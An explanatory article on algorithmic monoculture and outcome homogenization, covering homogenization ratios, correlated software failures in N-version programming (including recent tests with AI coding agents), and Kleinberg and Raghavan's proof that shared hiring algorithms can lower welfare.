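# Algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization

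## Monoculture, homogenization and how shared failure is measured

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share parts. The usual example is employers that screen applicants with the same vendor's software. Researchers study what happens to people, and to the quality of decisions, when decision-makers' errors are no longer independent.

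*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which three companies are hiring and ten great candidates apply to all of them. If every company wrongly rejects the same two candidates, each company has an error rate of 20%, eight candidates get three offers each, and two get none. If each company instead wrongly rejects a different pair, each error rate is still 20%, but six candidates get two offers and the other four get three. An auditor who examined the companies one at a time would see no difference between the two cases. The difference matters to the candidates because going from no offer to one usually matters far more than going from one to two.

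### What the terms mean

The strict sense of monoculture comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*: many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm. If that algorithm is deterministic and every company hires by the same criteria, an applicant who fails once fails everywhere. This is less fanciful than it sounds, because many employers buy their screening tools from a few vendors. By May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the algorithms of a single vendor, HireVue, according to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. (One vendor need not mean one algorithm, though. A vendor can fit a separate model for each client.)

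In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widened the term to cover different systems that share components, such as a training dataset or a pretrained model (a general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks). They took an example from the policy researcher Alex Engler, who studied the software that US colleges use to manage enrolment. Engler counted between five and ten prominent vendors, all working in much the same way, and suspected that students who did not fit the colleges' historical expectations would do badly with all of them.

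The two senses require different evidence. Shared failure is almost inevitable if everyone runs the same algorithm on the same inputs. But when systems only share components, how much they share can vary, and researchers have to test whether a given amount of sharing makes the systems fail together. Bommasani and colleagues called the claim that it does the "component-sharing hypothesis".

Developers can also end up with similar systems without buying or copying anything from each other. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) sort the choices that go into a model into three kinds. Developers make intentional choices knowing their effect, arbitrary choices at random, such as the random seed used in training, and conventional choices out of convenience, habit or lack of alternatives, such as adopting a popular model without asking whether it suits the job. When many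 developers follow the same conventions, their models tend to behave alike. Accuracy does not require this similarity, because for many tasks there are numerous models that have about the same error rate but disagree about individual cases, which is known as multiplicity. Two equally accurate screening models may therefore reject different people if their developers made different choices.

Polyculture is the opposite state, in which decision-makers use different algorithms whose errors are at least partly independent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) requires only that the algorithms be different. The added condition about errors matters because two algorithms with different code can still make the same errors, in which case an applicant wrongly rejected by one would also be rejected by the other.

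The remaining terms describe outcomes. Outcome homogenization means that individuals or groups receive the same outcome, especially a bad one, from all decision-makers. A systemic failure is a case that every system in the set gets wrong. Systemic exclusion occurs when a person is rejected by every decision-maker they apply to.

Failure and exclusion often coincide, but one can occur without the other. A decision can be wrong only if there is a right answer. A photograph either shows a cat or it doesn't, but employers can reasonably disagree about who deserves an interview, so studies of hiring often count rejections without judging whether each was a mistake. Some exclusion is also justified. Bommasani and colleagues note that a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam can expect rejection from every law firm.

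### From farming to computer security to hiring

The term "monoculture" comes from agriculture. A farmer who plants a single variety can lose the whole harvest to one disease. In the epidemic of 1969–1970, one strain of a fungus destroyed more than 15% of the US maize crop because the maize grown at the time had a trait that made it vulnerable to the strain's toxin.

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, computer scientists Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) argued that once an attacker finds a way into one computer, every computer with the same configuration is vulnerable too. They traced this argument to 1989, after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that could infect only a few types of machine. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) explicitly used the comparison with farming to argue against the dominance of Microsoft Windows. They also distinguished redundancy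 from diversity. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that exploits a flaw they all share.

Bruce Schneier, a co-author of that report, questioned the analogy in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010). He argued that potatoes are resilient because there are hundreds of varieties, so an organisation running two operating systems is scarcely better off than with one. It may even be worse off if non-experts have to configure both systems when experts could have locked down a single one. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) argues that a monoculture is quite defensible if software automatically varies the individual copies.

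All of these arguments concern a shock that the common system cannot handle, such as a blight, a worm or a change in conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan added a harm that needs no shock. In their model, competing firms that share an algorithm can make worse decisions on average even when it works as intended. Hedden and Raghavan, who doubt many of the objections to monoculture, warn against settling the matter by a quick comparison with crops, and on this they seem clearly right. The comparison explains why correlated failure might be dangerous, but researchers have to measure how correlated the failures of hiring tools or language models are.

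### The homogenization ratio and the independence baseline

Toups and colleagues start from a table they call the failure matrix. It has a row for each person and a column for each system, with a 1 where the system fails the person and a 0 elsewhere. The average of a column is that system's error rate. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure.

Counting such rows is a poor measure of homogenization by itself, because inaccurate systems fail together often even when they have no tendency to pick on the same people. Two systems that err at random half the time will both fail a quarter of all cases. Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 to divide the observed rate by the rate that chance would produce:

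H = P(all k systems fail) / (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ)

Here p₁ is the error rate of the first system, p₂ that of the second, and so on. The denominator is the independence baseline, the rate at which all the systems would fail on the same case if their failures were independent. A ratio of 0 means there are no joint failures, 1 means they are as common as under independence, and anything above 1 means they are more common.

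For the three companies, the baseline is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If all three reject the same two candidates, the observed rate is 0.2 and the ratio is 25. If their pairs have no candidate in common, both are 0. Toups and colleagues also compare the full distribution of outcomes with the baseline. The table shows this comparison for the ten candidates, sorted by how many companies wrongly reject them.

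| | No company | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same two candidates | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Different pairs | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent errors (expected) | 5.12 | 3.84 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

Every row contains six wrongful rejections in total. Toups and colleagues call outcomes homogeneous when the number of people whom every system gets right and the number whom every system gets wrong are both higher than the baseline predicts. The first row fits that description. In the second, the rejections are spread more evenly than expected by chance, which would take either luck or some coordination among the companies.

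The ratio's maximum depends on how accurate the systems are, since joint failures can be no more common than the failures of the most accurate system. Two systems that each fail half the time can have a ratio of at most 2, even if they fail on exactly the same cases, while two systems that each fail 1% of the time can reach 100. A ratio of 2 can therefore mean total overlap or very little. The ratio is also unstable when systems are accurate. Three systems with error rates of 1% would fail together about once in a million cases if their failures were independent, so a single joint failure in a sample of ten thousand gives a ratio of 100.

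A ratio above 1 does not show that sharing caused the failures, because some inputs are harder than others for almost any system. Researchers disagree about how a baseline should account for this.

Real applicants rarely apply everywhere, so the measure needs an adjustment. For each person, Bommasani and colleagues multiply the failure rates of only the decision-makers that person dealt with, then average these products over everyone to get the baseline. Someone who applied to two lenient firms and someone who applied to ten strict ones each contribute their own expected chance of being rejected by every firm they applied to.

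A group version measures whether the systems all fail members of the same race or sex unusually often. It can miss homogenization that the individual version detects. In a toy case from the same paper, Alice and Angelique belong to one group, and Bob and Bernardo to another. Two models both fail Alice and Bob and both get Angelique and Bernardo right. Each model has an error rate of 50%, so the baseline is 25%, but half of the people suffer a systemic failure, so the individual ratio is 2. Each model fails exactly half of each group, so the group ratio is 1. An audit by group would therefore not detect that both models fail the same two people.

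### Error correlation between two systems

For a pair of systems there is a more familiar measure, the correlation between their errors, written ρ. Treat each system's error as a variable that equals 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't. The covariance of the two variables is the joint failure rate minus p₁p₂, and the correlation is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Rearranging gives the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use:

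P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1−p₁)) · √(p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the independence baseline, and the second is the extra joint failure from correlated errors. The total cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because the systems cannot fail together more often than the better one fails.

If two systems have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both fail in 0.5% of cases. If the better system fails only where the worse one also fails, both fail in 5% of cases, ten times as often, even though each system's accuracy is unchanged. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, both fail in about 2.5% of cases.

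The correlation at the 5% maximum is about 0.69. It can reach 1 only when the two systems make identical errors, which is impossible if their error rates differ. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a share of the highest value that the two error rates permit, so that the greatest possible overlap counts as 1 whatever the systems' accuracies.

Correlation and the homogenization ratio measure slightly different things and can give quite different impressions of the same pair of systems. If two systems have error rates of 10% and 5%, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a ratio of nearly 5. If both have error rates of 50%, the same correlation corresponds to a ratio of only 1.3. Yet the less accurate pair's joint failure rate is 7.5 percentage points above its baseline, compared with about 2 for the more accurate pair. It is usually safest to look at the joint failure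 rate and the separate error rates alongside either summary.

With three or more systems, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the systems fail together. Three systems can each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, and still all fail together in a quarter of cases, compared with an eighth if they were independent. The homogenization ratio captures this difference because it is based directly on the cases where every system fails.

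### Lower quality and concentrated failure

Monoculture might do harm in two ways. It might lower the average quality of decisions, so that firms collectively hire weaker people or a set of systems makes more mistakes overall. Or it might concentrate mistakes on the same people without changing the total number. The first harm falls on the decision-makers and anyone who depends on their choices, and the second falls on the people who are rejected everywhere.

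Either harm can occur without the other. The two hiring patterns at the start had the same error rate and differed only in how concentrated the errors were. Average quality can also get worse without anyone being shut out. If each of the three companies wrongly rejects three of the ten candidates, with no overlap, the error rate rises from 20% to 30% and nine people lose an offer, but all ten still have at least two. Whether this is better than a 20% error rate with two people shut out depends on how much worse it is to have no offer than to have one fewer, which the error rate doesn't measure.

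Kleinberg and Raghavan caution that a shared algorithm can harm a few applicants and also make decisions worse overall, so better decisions may not offset the harm. Joint failure is the wrong measure where a single failure is enough to cause harm. The relevant measure in those cases is the chance that at least one system fails, and for given error rates, more overlap between failures lowers that chance.

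## Twenty-seven programs written separately that failed on the same inputs

Systems can fail together even if they share no code. Much of the early evidence comes from software engineering. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to make critical systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all N programs on the same input and uses the answer that most of them give. If a bug makes one of three programs give a wrong answer, the computer uses the answer the other two agree on.

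The idea came from hardware, where a spare component can take over when another wears out. Identical copies of a program share the same bugs, so engineers hoped that separately written programs would have different bugs and fail independently.

Independent failures would have saved a lot of testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculate in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a program must pass about 4,600 tests in a row to show, with 99% confidence, that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses. The number of tests grows in proportion, so showing at most one failure in a million uses would take about 4.6 million. If two programs failed independently, engineers could instead test each to one in 1,000 and multiply the rates to get one in a million.

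By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 relied on a pair of programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways around Gothenburg turned signals red if two programs disagreed. Some advocates argued that voting among the outputs of several versions of a program would make up for less reliable versions, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

### The experiment

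Knight and Leveson (1986) suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they gave the same specification to students in advanced classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The decision depends on fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

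The students all wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other, though they could consult any reference book. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 true-or-false results was wrong. They estimated that a million such cases corresponded to about twenty years of use.

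Six of the programs never failed, and the worst got more than 99% of cases right. The average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and at least three failed on more than half of those.

| Programs failing on the same case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

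To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each program's observed failure rate and computed the chance that no program fails on a given case (P₀) and that exactly one does (P₁):

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Multiplying the last figure by a million gives the expected number of joint failures. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) puts this number at 127, about a tenth of the number observed. Knight and Leveson reported the gap as a z-score of 100.51, so the observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected count. A score of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

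Programs from the two universities failed on the same inputs even though the universities taught separately. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of those cases. If the two programs had failed independently, their expected overlap would have been less than one case.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those same inputs. Knight and Leveson attributed it to a poor grasp of geometry rather than to the specification, which earlier use had already helped to debug.

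### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, criticized the experiment for years, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics mainly complained that the students had followed a casual process, with only 200 acceptance tests, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had done their own testing before the acceptance tests, and that the resulting programs failed only 0.07% of the time. Individual programs failed 27% of the time in the one UCLA experiment with a published rate for them, although Knight and Leveson conceded that its test cases may have been chosen to be difficult.

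Avizienis and Lyu also pointed to a later UCLA experiment in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a vote can go wrong without identical faults. Knight and Leveson had found apparently unrelated faults, in different parts of different programs, that caused failures on the same inputs. Four of their students had also made the same mistake about comparing angles, but it caused joint failures on only eight cases. The UCLA team had not published failure rates or tested for independence, so its results could not contradict Knight and Leveson's.

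Another objection was that the six-page specification left little room for diversity compared with UCLA's 64-page one. Knight and Leveson seem to be right on this point. The UCLA specification was long partly because it told programmers which algorithms to use, which makes programs more alike.

Joseph had a better point about what counts as failure. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failing whenever most of its programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed, arguing that a system that cannot produce an answer has failed too. That is right for an interceptor, but a railway can stop its trains when the programs disagree, so for a railway it matters a great deal whether the wrong answers match.

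A NASA-led group that included Kelly tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, so the critics were wrong on that point. They may still have been right that a better process helps. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner protocol greatly reduced joint failures. This is compatible with Knight and Leveson's conclusion, which was only that independence did not hold for their problem and that nobody should assume it in crucial systems.

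### Why separate programmers fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs can fail together even if their programmers have no contact. They considered the population of programs that programmers might write for a specification. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x. Later authors call θ the difficulty function. Its average over the inputs that occur in use, E[θ], is the failure rate p of a randomly chosen program.

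Now draw two programs separately. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and the first draw has no effect on the second, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

because the variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − p². The term p² is the independence baseline. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard (ignoring inputs that never occur).

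Suppose that a tenth of inputs have θ = 0.5 and the rest have θ = 0. Then p is 5%, and if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, ten times as high, because the first program can fail only on an input from the hard tenth, where the second program's chance of failing is 50% rather than 5%.

Even highly reliable programs can have this problem, because it depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a typical program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs in the example are harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

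Adding programs can even make a majority vote more likely to fail. On an input that 60% of programs get wrong, one program chosen at random fails 60% of the time, a majority vote of three fails about 65% of the time, and the failure rate approaches 100% as more programs are added.

The theorem is about averages over many possible draws, so a particular pair of programs may do much better or worse. It also does not explain why an input is hard. The cause could be subtle geometry, an ambiguous specification or a textbook that everyone consulted. θ therefore depends on the programmers and their methods as well as the inputs, and a different population of programmers could find different inputs hard.

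### What different methods can add

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Suppose that one team uses method A and another uses method B, where a method might mean a programming language, a testing regime or a type of algorithm. Each method has its own difficulty function. On input x, the two programs fail together with probability θA(x)θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives

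P(both fail) = pA · pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose each method has θ = 0.5 on a tenth of inputs, but not necessarily the same tenth. If the two tenths are identical, the joint failure rate is 2.5%, as before. If half of each is shared, the rate is 1.25%. The rate matches the independence baseline of 0.25% only if the overlap is 1% of all inputs, as chance would produce, and it is zero if there is no overlap.

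Mixing methods has an advantage even if the covariance is positive. Since (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, the joint failure rate of an A–B pair is never higher than the average of the rates for an A–A pair and a B–B pair. So if the two methods are about equally good, a mixed pair is at least as safe as two programs written with the same method. If B is much less reliable, though, two A programs may still beat a mixed pair. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that this result is for systems that fail only if both programs fail. Mixing methods can make a two-out-of-three vote worse.

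In practice, nobody knows the difficulty functions in advance. Estimating them would require writing many programs with each method, which no ordinary project can afford.

### How much diversity gains in practice

Knight and Leveson's programs show that voting can help a great deal even when programs don't fail independently. The average failure rate was about 700 in a million for single programs and 40 in a million for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about one in a million. Some groups of three were still considerably less reliable than some single programs.

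There is less evidence from industry. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with commercial programmers in which a second version caught about 70% of the failures that the first would have caused alone. It is harder to say whether the money would have been better spent on improving one program. Airbus used diverse software in the A320. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

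Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at that level of reliability.

AI has recently made extra versions cheap to produce, so researchers have repeated the old experiments on a larger scale. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents from several companies and obtained 48 acceptable programs in three languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, which changing the programming language does not prevent. They computed the circle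 through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them, and the two circles differ if the points form an obtuse triangle.

Voting in threes still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

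*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test, in which twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming languages or prompts.

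The best evidence for Littlewood and Miller's idea comes from Almeida and colleagues, who compared thousands of programs that people wrote before AI assistance was common with thousands from language models. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. Pairs from the same source consistently failed together more often than independent programs would, but pairs of one human and one AI program usually did better. On one problem, for programs that fail once in 100,000 cases, pairing cut the failure rate by a factor of 212 for two human programs, 119 for two AI programs and 407 for a mixed pair. Independence would have given a factor of 100,000. In some other comparisons, mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, which is possible when the covariance is negative. But these were small competition problems, and at such low failure rates a single remaining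 fault can dominate the result.

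## Two firms that hire worse by sharing a better algorithm

Voting among programs helps because a single system collects all the answers and compares them. Employers who compete for the same applicants don't pool their opinions this way, but they can still benefit from having separate ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can hire worse people when both switch to a more accurate algorithm, even though switching is the right decision for each firm.

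### The model

Two firms hire from a pool of n candidates with true values x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ. A candidate's value is what either firm would gain by hiring them. Neither firm can observe these values, so each relies on a ranking that contains random errors. An accuracy parameter, θ, controls how large the errors tend to be. As θ grows, the ranking approaches the true order, and the average value of its top-ranked candidate rises.

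Each firm has one job to fill and can rank the candidates using either its own human evaluator, whose accuracy is θH, or an algorithm with a higher accuracy, θA. The two firms' evaluators are equally accurate and make their errors independently. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, with the same errors.

Once both firms have chosen, they hire in random order. The first firm hires the top candidate on its list, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available. Candidates accept any offer they get. Social welfare is the combined value of the two people hired, so it doesn't include how the applicants themselves fare.

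### A worked example

Suppose there are three candidates: Rosa is worth 2, Lee 1 and Tim 0. The Mallows model (1957), a standard model of noisy rankings, gives each of the six possible rankings a probability proportional to qᵈ, where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and q is between 0 and 1. A smaller q means a more accurate ranking. Let q be 0.5 for the human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm.

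| Ranking | Pairs out of order | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, Lee, Tim | 0 | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| Rosa, Tim, Lee | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Lee, Rosa, Tim | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Lee, Tim, Rosa | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| Tim, Rosa, Lee | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| Tim, Lee, Rosa | 3 | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The algorithm puts Rosa first 59.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a human. A firm with no competitor should therefore use the algorithm, which would give it a hire worth 1.472 on average instead of 1.429.

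Sharing the algorithm makes the second hire worse. If both firms use it, the second firm gets the second name on the list that the first firm has just used. Rosa and Tim are equally likely to be second, so the second hire is worth exactly 1 on average.

If both firms use humans, the second firm has a fresh ranking. Its rival has hired Rosa with probability 4/7, Lee with probability 2/7 and Tim with probability 1/7. With Rosa gone, the second firm's evaluator prefers Lee to Tim two-thirds of the time, so the average hire is worth 0.667. With Lee gone, the evaluator prefers Rosa to Tim 16 times in 21, for an average of 1.524. With Tim gone, the evaluator prefers Rosa to Lee two-thirds of the time, for an average of 1.667. Overall, the second hire is worth

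4/7 × 0.667 + 2/7 × 1.524 + 1/7 × 1.667 = 1.054

The two hires are therefore worth 1.429 + 1.054 = 2.483 with two humans and 1.472 + 1.000 = 2.472 with the shared algorithm. The algorithm raises the value of the first hire by 0.043 but lowers that of the second by 0.054. Rosa, the best candidate, ends up without a job 12.7% of the time if both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% of the time if both use humans, even though the algorithm is more likely than a human to rank her first.

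The firms choose their rankings before they know who will hire first, so each firm's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs from hiring first and hiring second. The table gives Firm 1's payoff, then Firm 2's, then the total.

| | Firm 2 uses a human | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses a human** | 1.241, 1.241 (total 2.483) | 1.229, 1.277 (total 2.505) |
| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | 1.277, 1.229 (total 2.505) | 1.236, 1.236 (total 2.472) |

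If Firm 2 uses a human, Firm 1 gets 1.277 from the algorithm and 1.241 from a human. If Firm 2 uses the algorithm, Firm 1 gets 1.236 from the algorithm and 1.229 from a human. Firm 1 does better with the algorithm either way, so using it is a dominant strategy. The same is true for Firm 2, so both firms use the algorithm and each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if both used humans.

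Neither firm would easily notice what had gone wrong. Suppose both start with human evaluators and Firm 1 switches to the algorithm first. Its hires improve by 0.035. When Firm 2 switches too, its own hires improve by 0.007, but Firm 1's get worse by 0.041, which is more than Firm 1 had gained. Each firm could compare its hires just before and just after its own switch and correctly conclude that the algorithm had helped.

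### The theorem and its proof

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem says that this can happen whatever the accuracy of the human evaluators, provided that two conditions hold. They call one a *preference for the first position*. Take two independent rankings, π and σ, of equal accuracy. Let π₁ be the value of the top candidate in π, π₂ the value of the second, and so on. The condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

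In words, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second, even when another equally good ranking puts a different candidate first. This isn't obvious, because the disagreement suggests the first choice may be a mistake. In the example, a human's first choice is worth 0.43 more than the second on average, but only 0.095 more when the other human has a different first choice.

The other condition is a *preference for weaker competition*. It says that a firm that hires second, using a human evaluator, does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking. Let π and τ be independent human rankings and σ a more accurate one, and write π₁(−c) for the value of the top candidate in π once candidate c has gone. The condition is

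E[π₁(−σ's top candidate)] < E[π₁(−τ's top candidate)]

In the example, if the second firm uses a human evaluator, its hire is worth 1.029 when its rival hired first using the algorithm and 1.054 when its rival hired first using a human. The first figure is lower because a rival using the algorithm is more likely to have already hired Rosa.

If both conditions hold at every level of accuracy, then for any human accuracy θH there is some higher algorithm accuracy θA at which each firm does strictly better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. At that accuracy, social welfare would still be higher if both firms used humans.

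The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as a human. The first firm has hired the top candidate in the algorithm's ranking, σ. The second firm can either hire the next candidate in σ or use a fresh human ranking, π. If π has the same top candidate, the firm hires the second candidate in π, who is worth as much on average as the second in σ. If π has a different top candidate, the firm hires π₁ instead of σ₂. Because the two rankings are equally accurate, σ₂ is worth the same on average as π₂ in these cases, so the average gain from the fresh ranking is E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁]. The preference for the first position makes this gain positive. For two rankings with q = 0.5, the top candidates differ 4/7 of the time, so the fresh ranking adds 4/7 × 0.095 = 0.054 on average.

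Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that wants to hire two people. It ranks the candidates and hires the first. It could then hire the second candidate on its list, or meet again the next day, rank everyone again and hire whoever ranks highest among those left. Under this condition, the committee should meet again.

Now make the algorithm gradually more accurate. Let F(A) be the average value of the first hire if the first firm uses the algorithm, and F(H) the same with a human. Let S(A, H) be the average value of the second hire if the first firm uses the algorithm and the second a human, and so on. If a firm's rival uses a human, the algorithm is always the better choice, because either ranking would be independent of the rival's and only accuracy matters. If the rival uses the algorithm, the firm has to compare

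F(A) + S(A, A) with F(H) + S(A, H)

(Each side should be halved, since the firm is equally likely to hire first or second, but that doesn't affect the comparison.) The right side is larger when the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, because of the value of a fresh ranking, and the left side is larger when the algorithm is almost perfect. Both sides change continuously with accuracy, so they are equal at some accuracy in between, where the firm is indifferent.

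The left side of the comparison is also the social welfare when both firms use the algorithm. At the point of indifference, therefore,

F(A) + S(A, A) = F(H) + S(A, H) < F(H) + S(H, H)

The inequality is the preference for weaker competition, and the last expression is social welfare with two humans. So when a firm is indifferent between joining its rival on the algorithm and using a human, welfare would be strictly higher if both firms used humans. If the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate, the firm strictly prefers it, but welfare is still lower than with two humans, which completes the proof. In the example, the firms are indifferent when the algorithm's q is about 0.468. Total value is then 2.463 with the shared algorithm and 2.483 with two humans.

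The firms in the example do worse because each has to choose one method before knowing whether it will hire first or second, and the algorithm's advantage when hiring first outweighs its disadvantage when hiring second. If they knew the order, the first firm would use the algorithm and the second would use a human, because a fresh ranking would be worth 1.029 to the second firm and the shared one only 1. The total would then be 2.501, higher than if both used humans.

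### Braess's paradox and the prisoner's dilemma

Kleinberg and Raghavan liken their result to a paradox from 1968, when the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's journey take longer. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, work through his example, in which six cars can take either of two routes between the same two points. Each route has one stretch that jams easily, where each driver's travel time is 10 times the number of cars, and one slow stretch, where it is 50 plus the number of cars. Three cars take each route, so each driver's total travel time is 30 + 53 = 83.

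A new link then lets drivers take both of the easily jammed stretches and avoid both slow ones. The travel time on the link is 10 plus the number of cars on it. While nobody uses it, the new route appears to take only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70, so drivers start to switch. They stop when each of the three routes has two cars. Every journey now takes 92, and no driver can do better by changing route.

The algorithm is like the new road in Braess's paradox, because each firm gains by using it but makes things worse for the other. Both paradoxes also occur only in a middle range. In Braess's example, the new road makes everyone worse off only if the number of cars is between about 2.6 and 8.9. With fewer cars the road doesn't jam badly enough, and with more cars nobody uses it. Planners have seen traffic improve after a road was closed, as when New York shut 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990.

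The best traffic plan in Braess's example leaves the new link empty, but the best outcome in the hiring example, a total of 2.505, has one firm using the algorithm and the other a human. Banning the algorithm would be the second-best option, ahead of having both firms use it. Tolls can get drivers to spread themselves efficiently, and a fee would do the same for the firms. If the algorithm cost each user between 0.007 and 0.035 (in the same units as the candidates' values), one firm would buy it and the other would not. The model ignores the cost of both methods, however. In practice, software is probably cheaper than recruiters, which would make firms more likely to share it.

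The payoff table also has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both get longer sentences than if both had stayed silent. In the usual version, the suspects do best as a pair when both stay silent, whereas the two firms would do best by taking turns using the algorithm, which would give each an average of 1.253.

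### Which ranking models satisfy the conditions

The Mallows model satisfies both conditions for any set of candidate values, so the theorem always applies to it. Kleinberg and Raghavan advise some caution about this, because the model ignores how far apart the candidates are. If two candidates are next to each other in the true order, an evaluator is just as likely to confuse them when one is far better as when they are nearly equal. Widening the gaps between candidates can therefore make the damage from a shared ranking arbitrarily large.

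Random utility models are more realistic in this respect. The evaluator ranks candidates by their true value plus random noise, so it is more likely to misorder candidates whose values are close. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both conditions hold for three candidates if the noise follows a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. They left open whether the conditions hold for larger pools with normal noise. They also found a case with Laplace noise and fifteen candidates in which the preference for the first position fails, so the firm that hires second does better by taking the next name on its rival's list than by using an equally accurate evaluator of its own.

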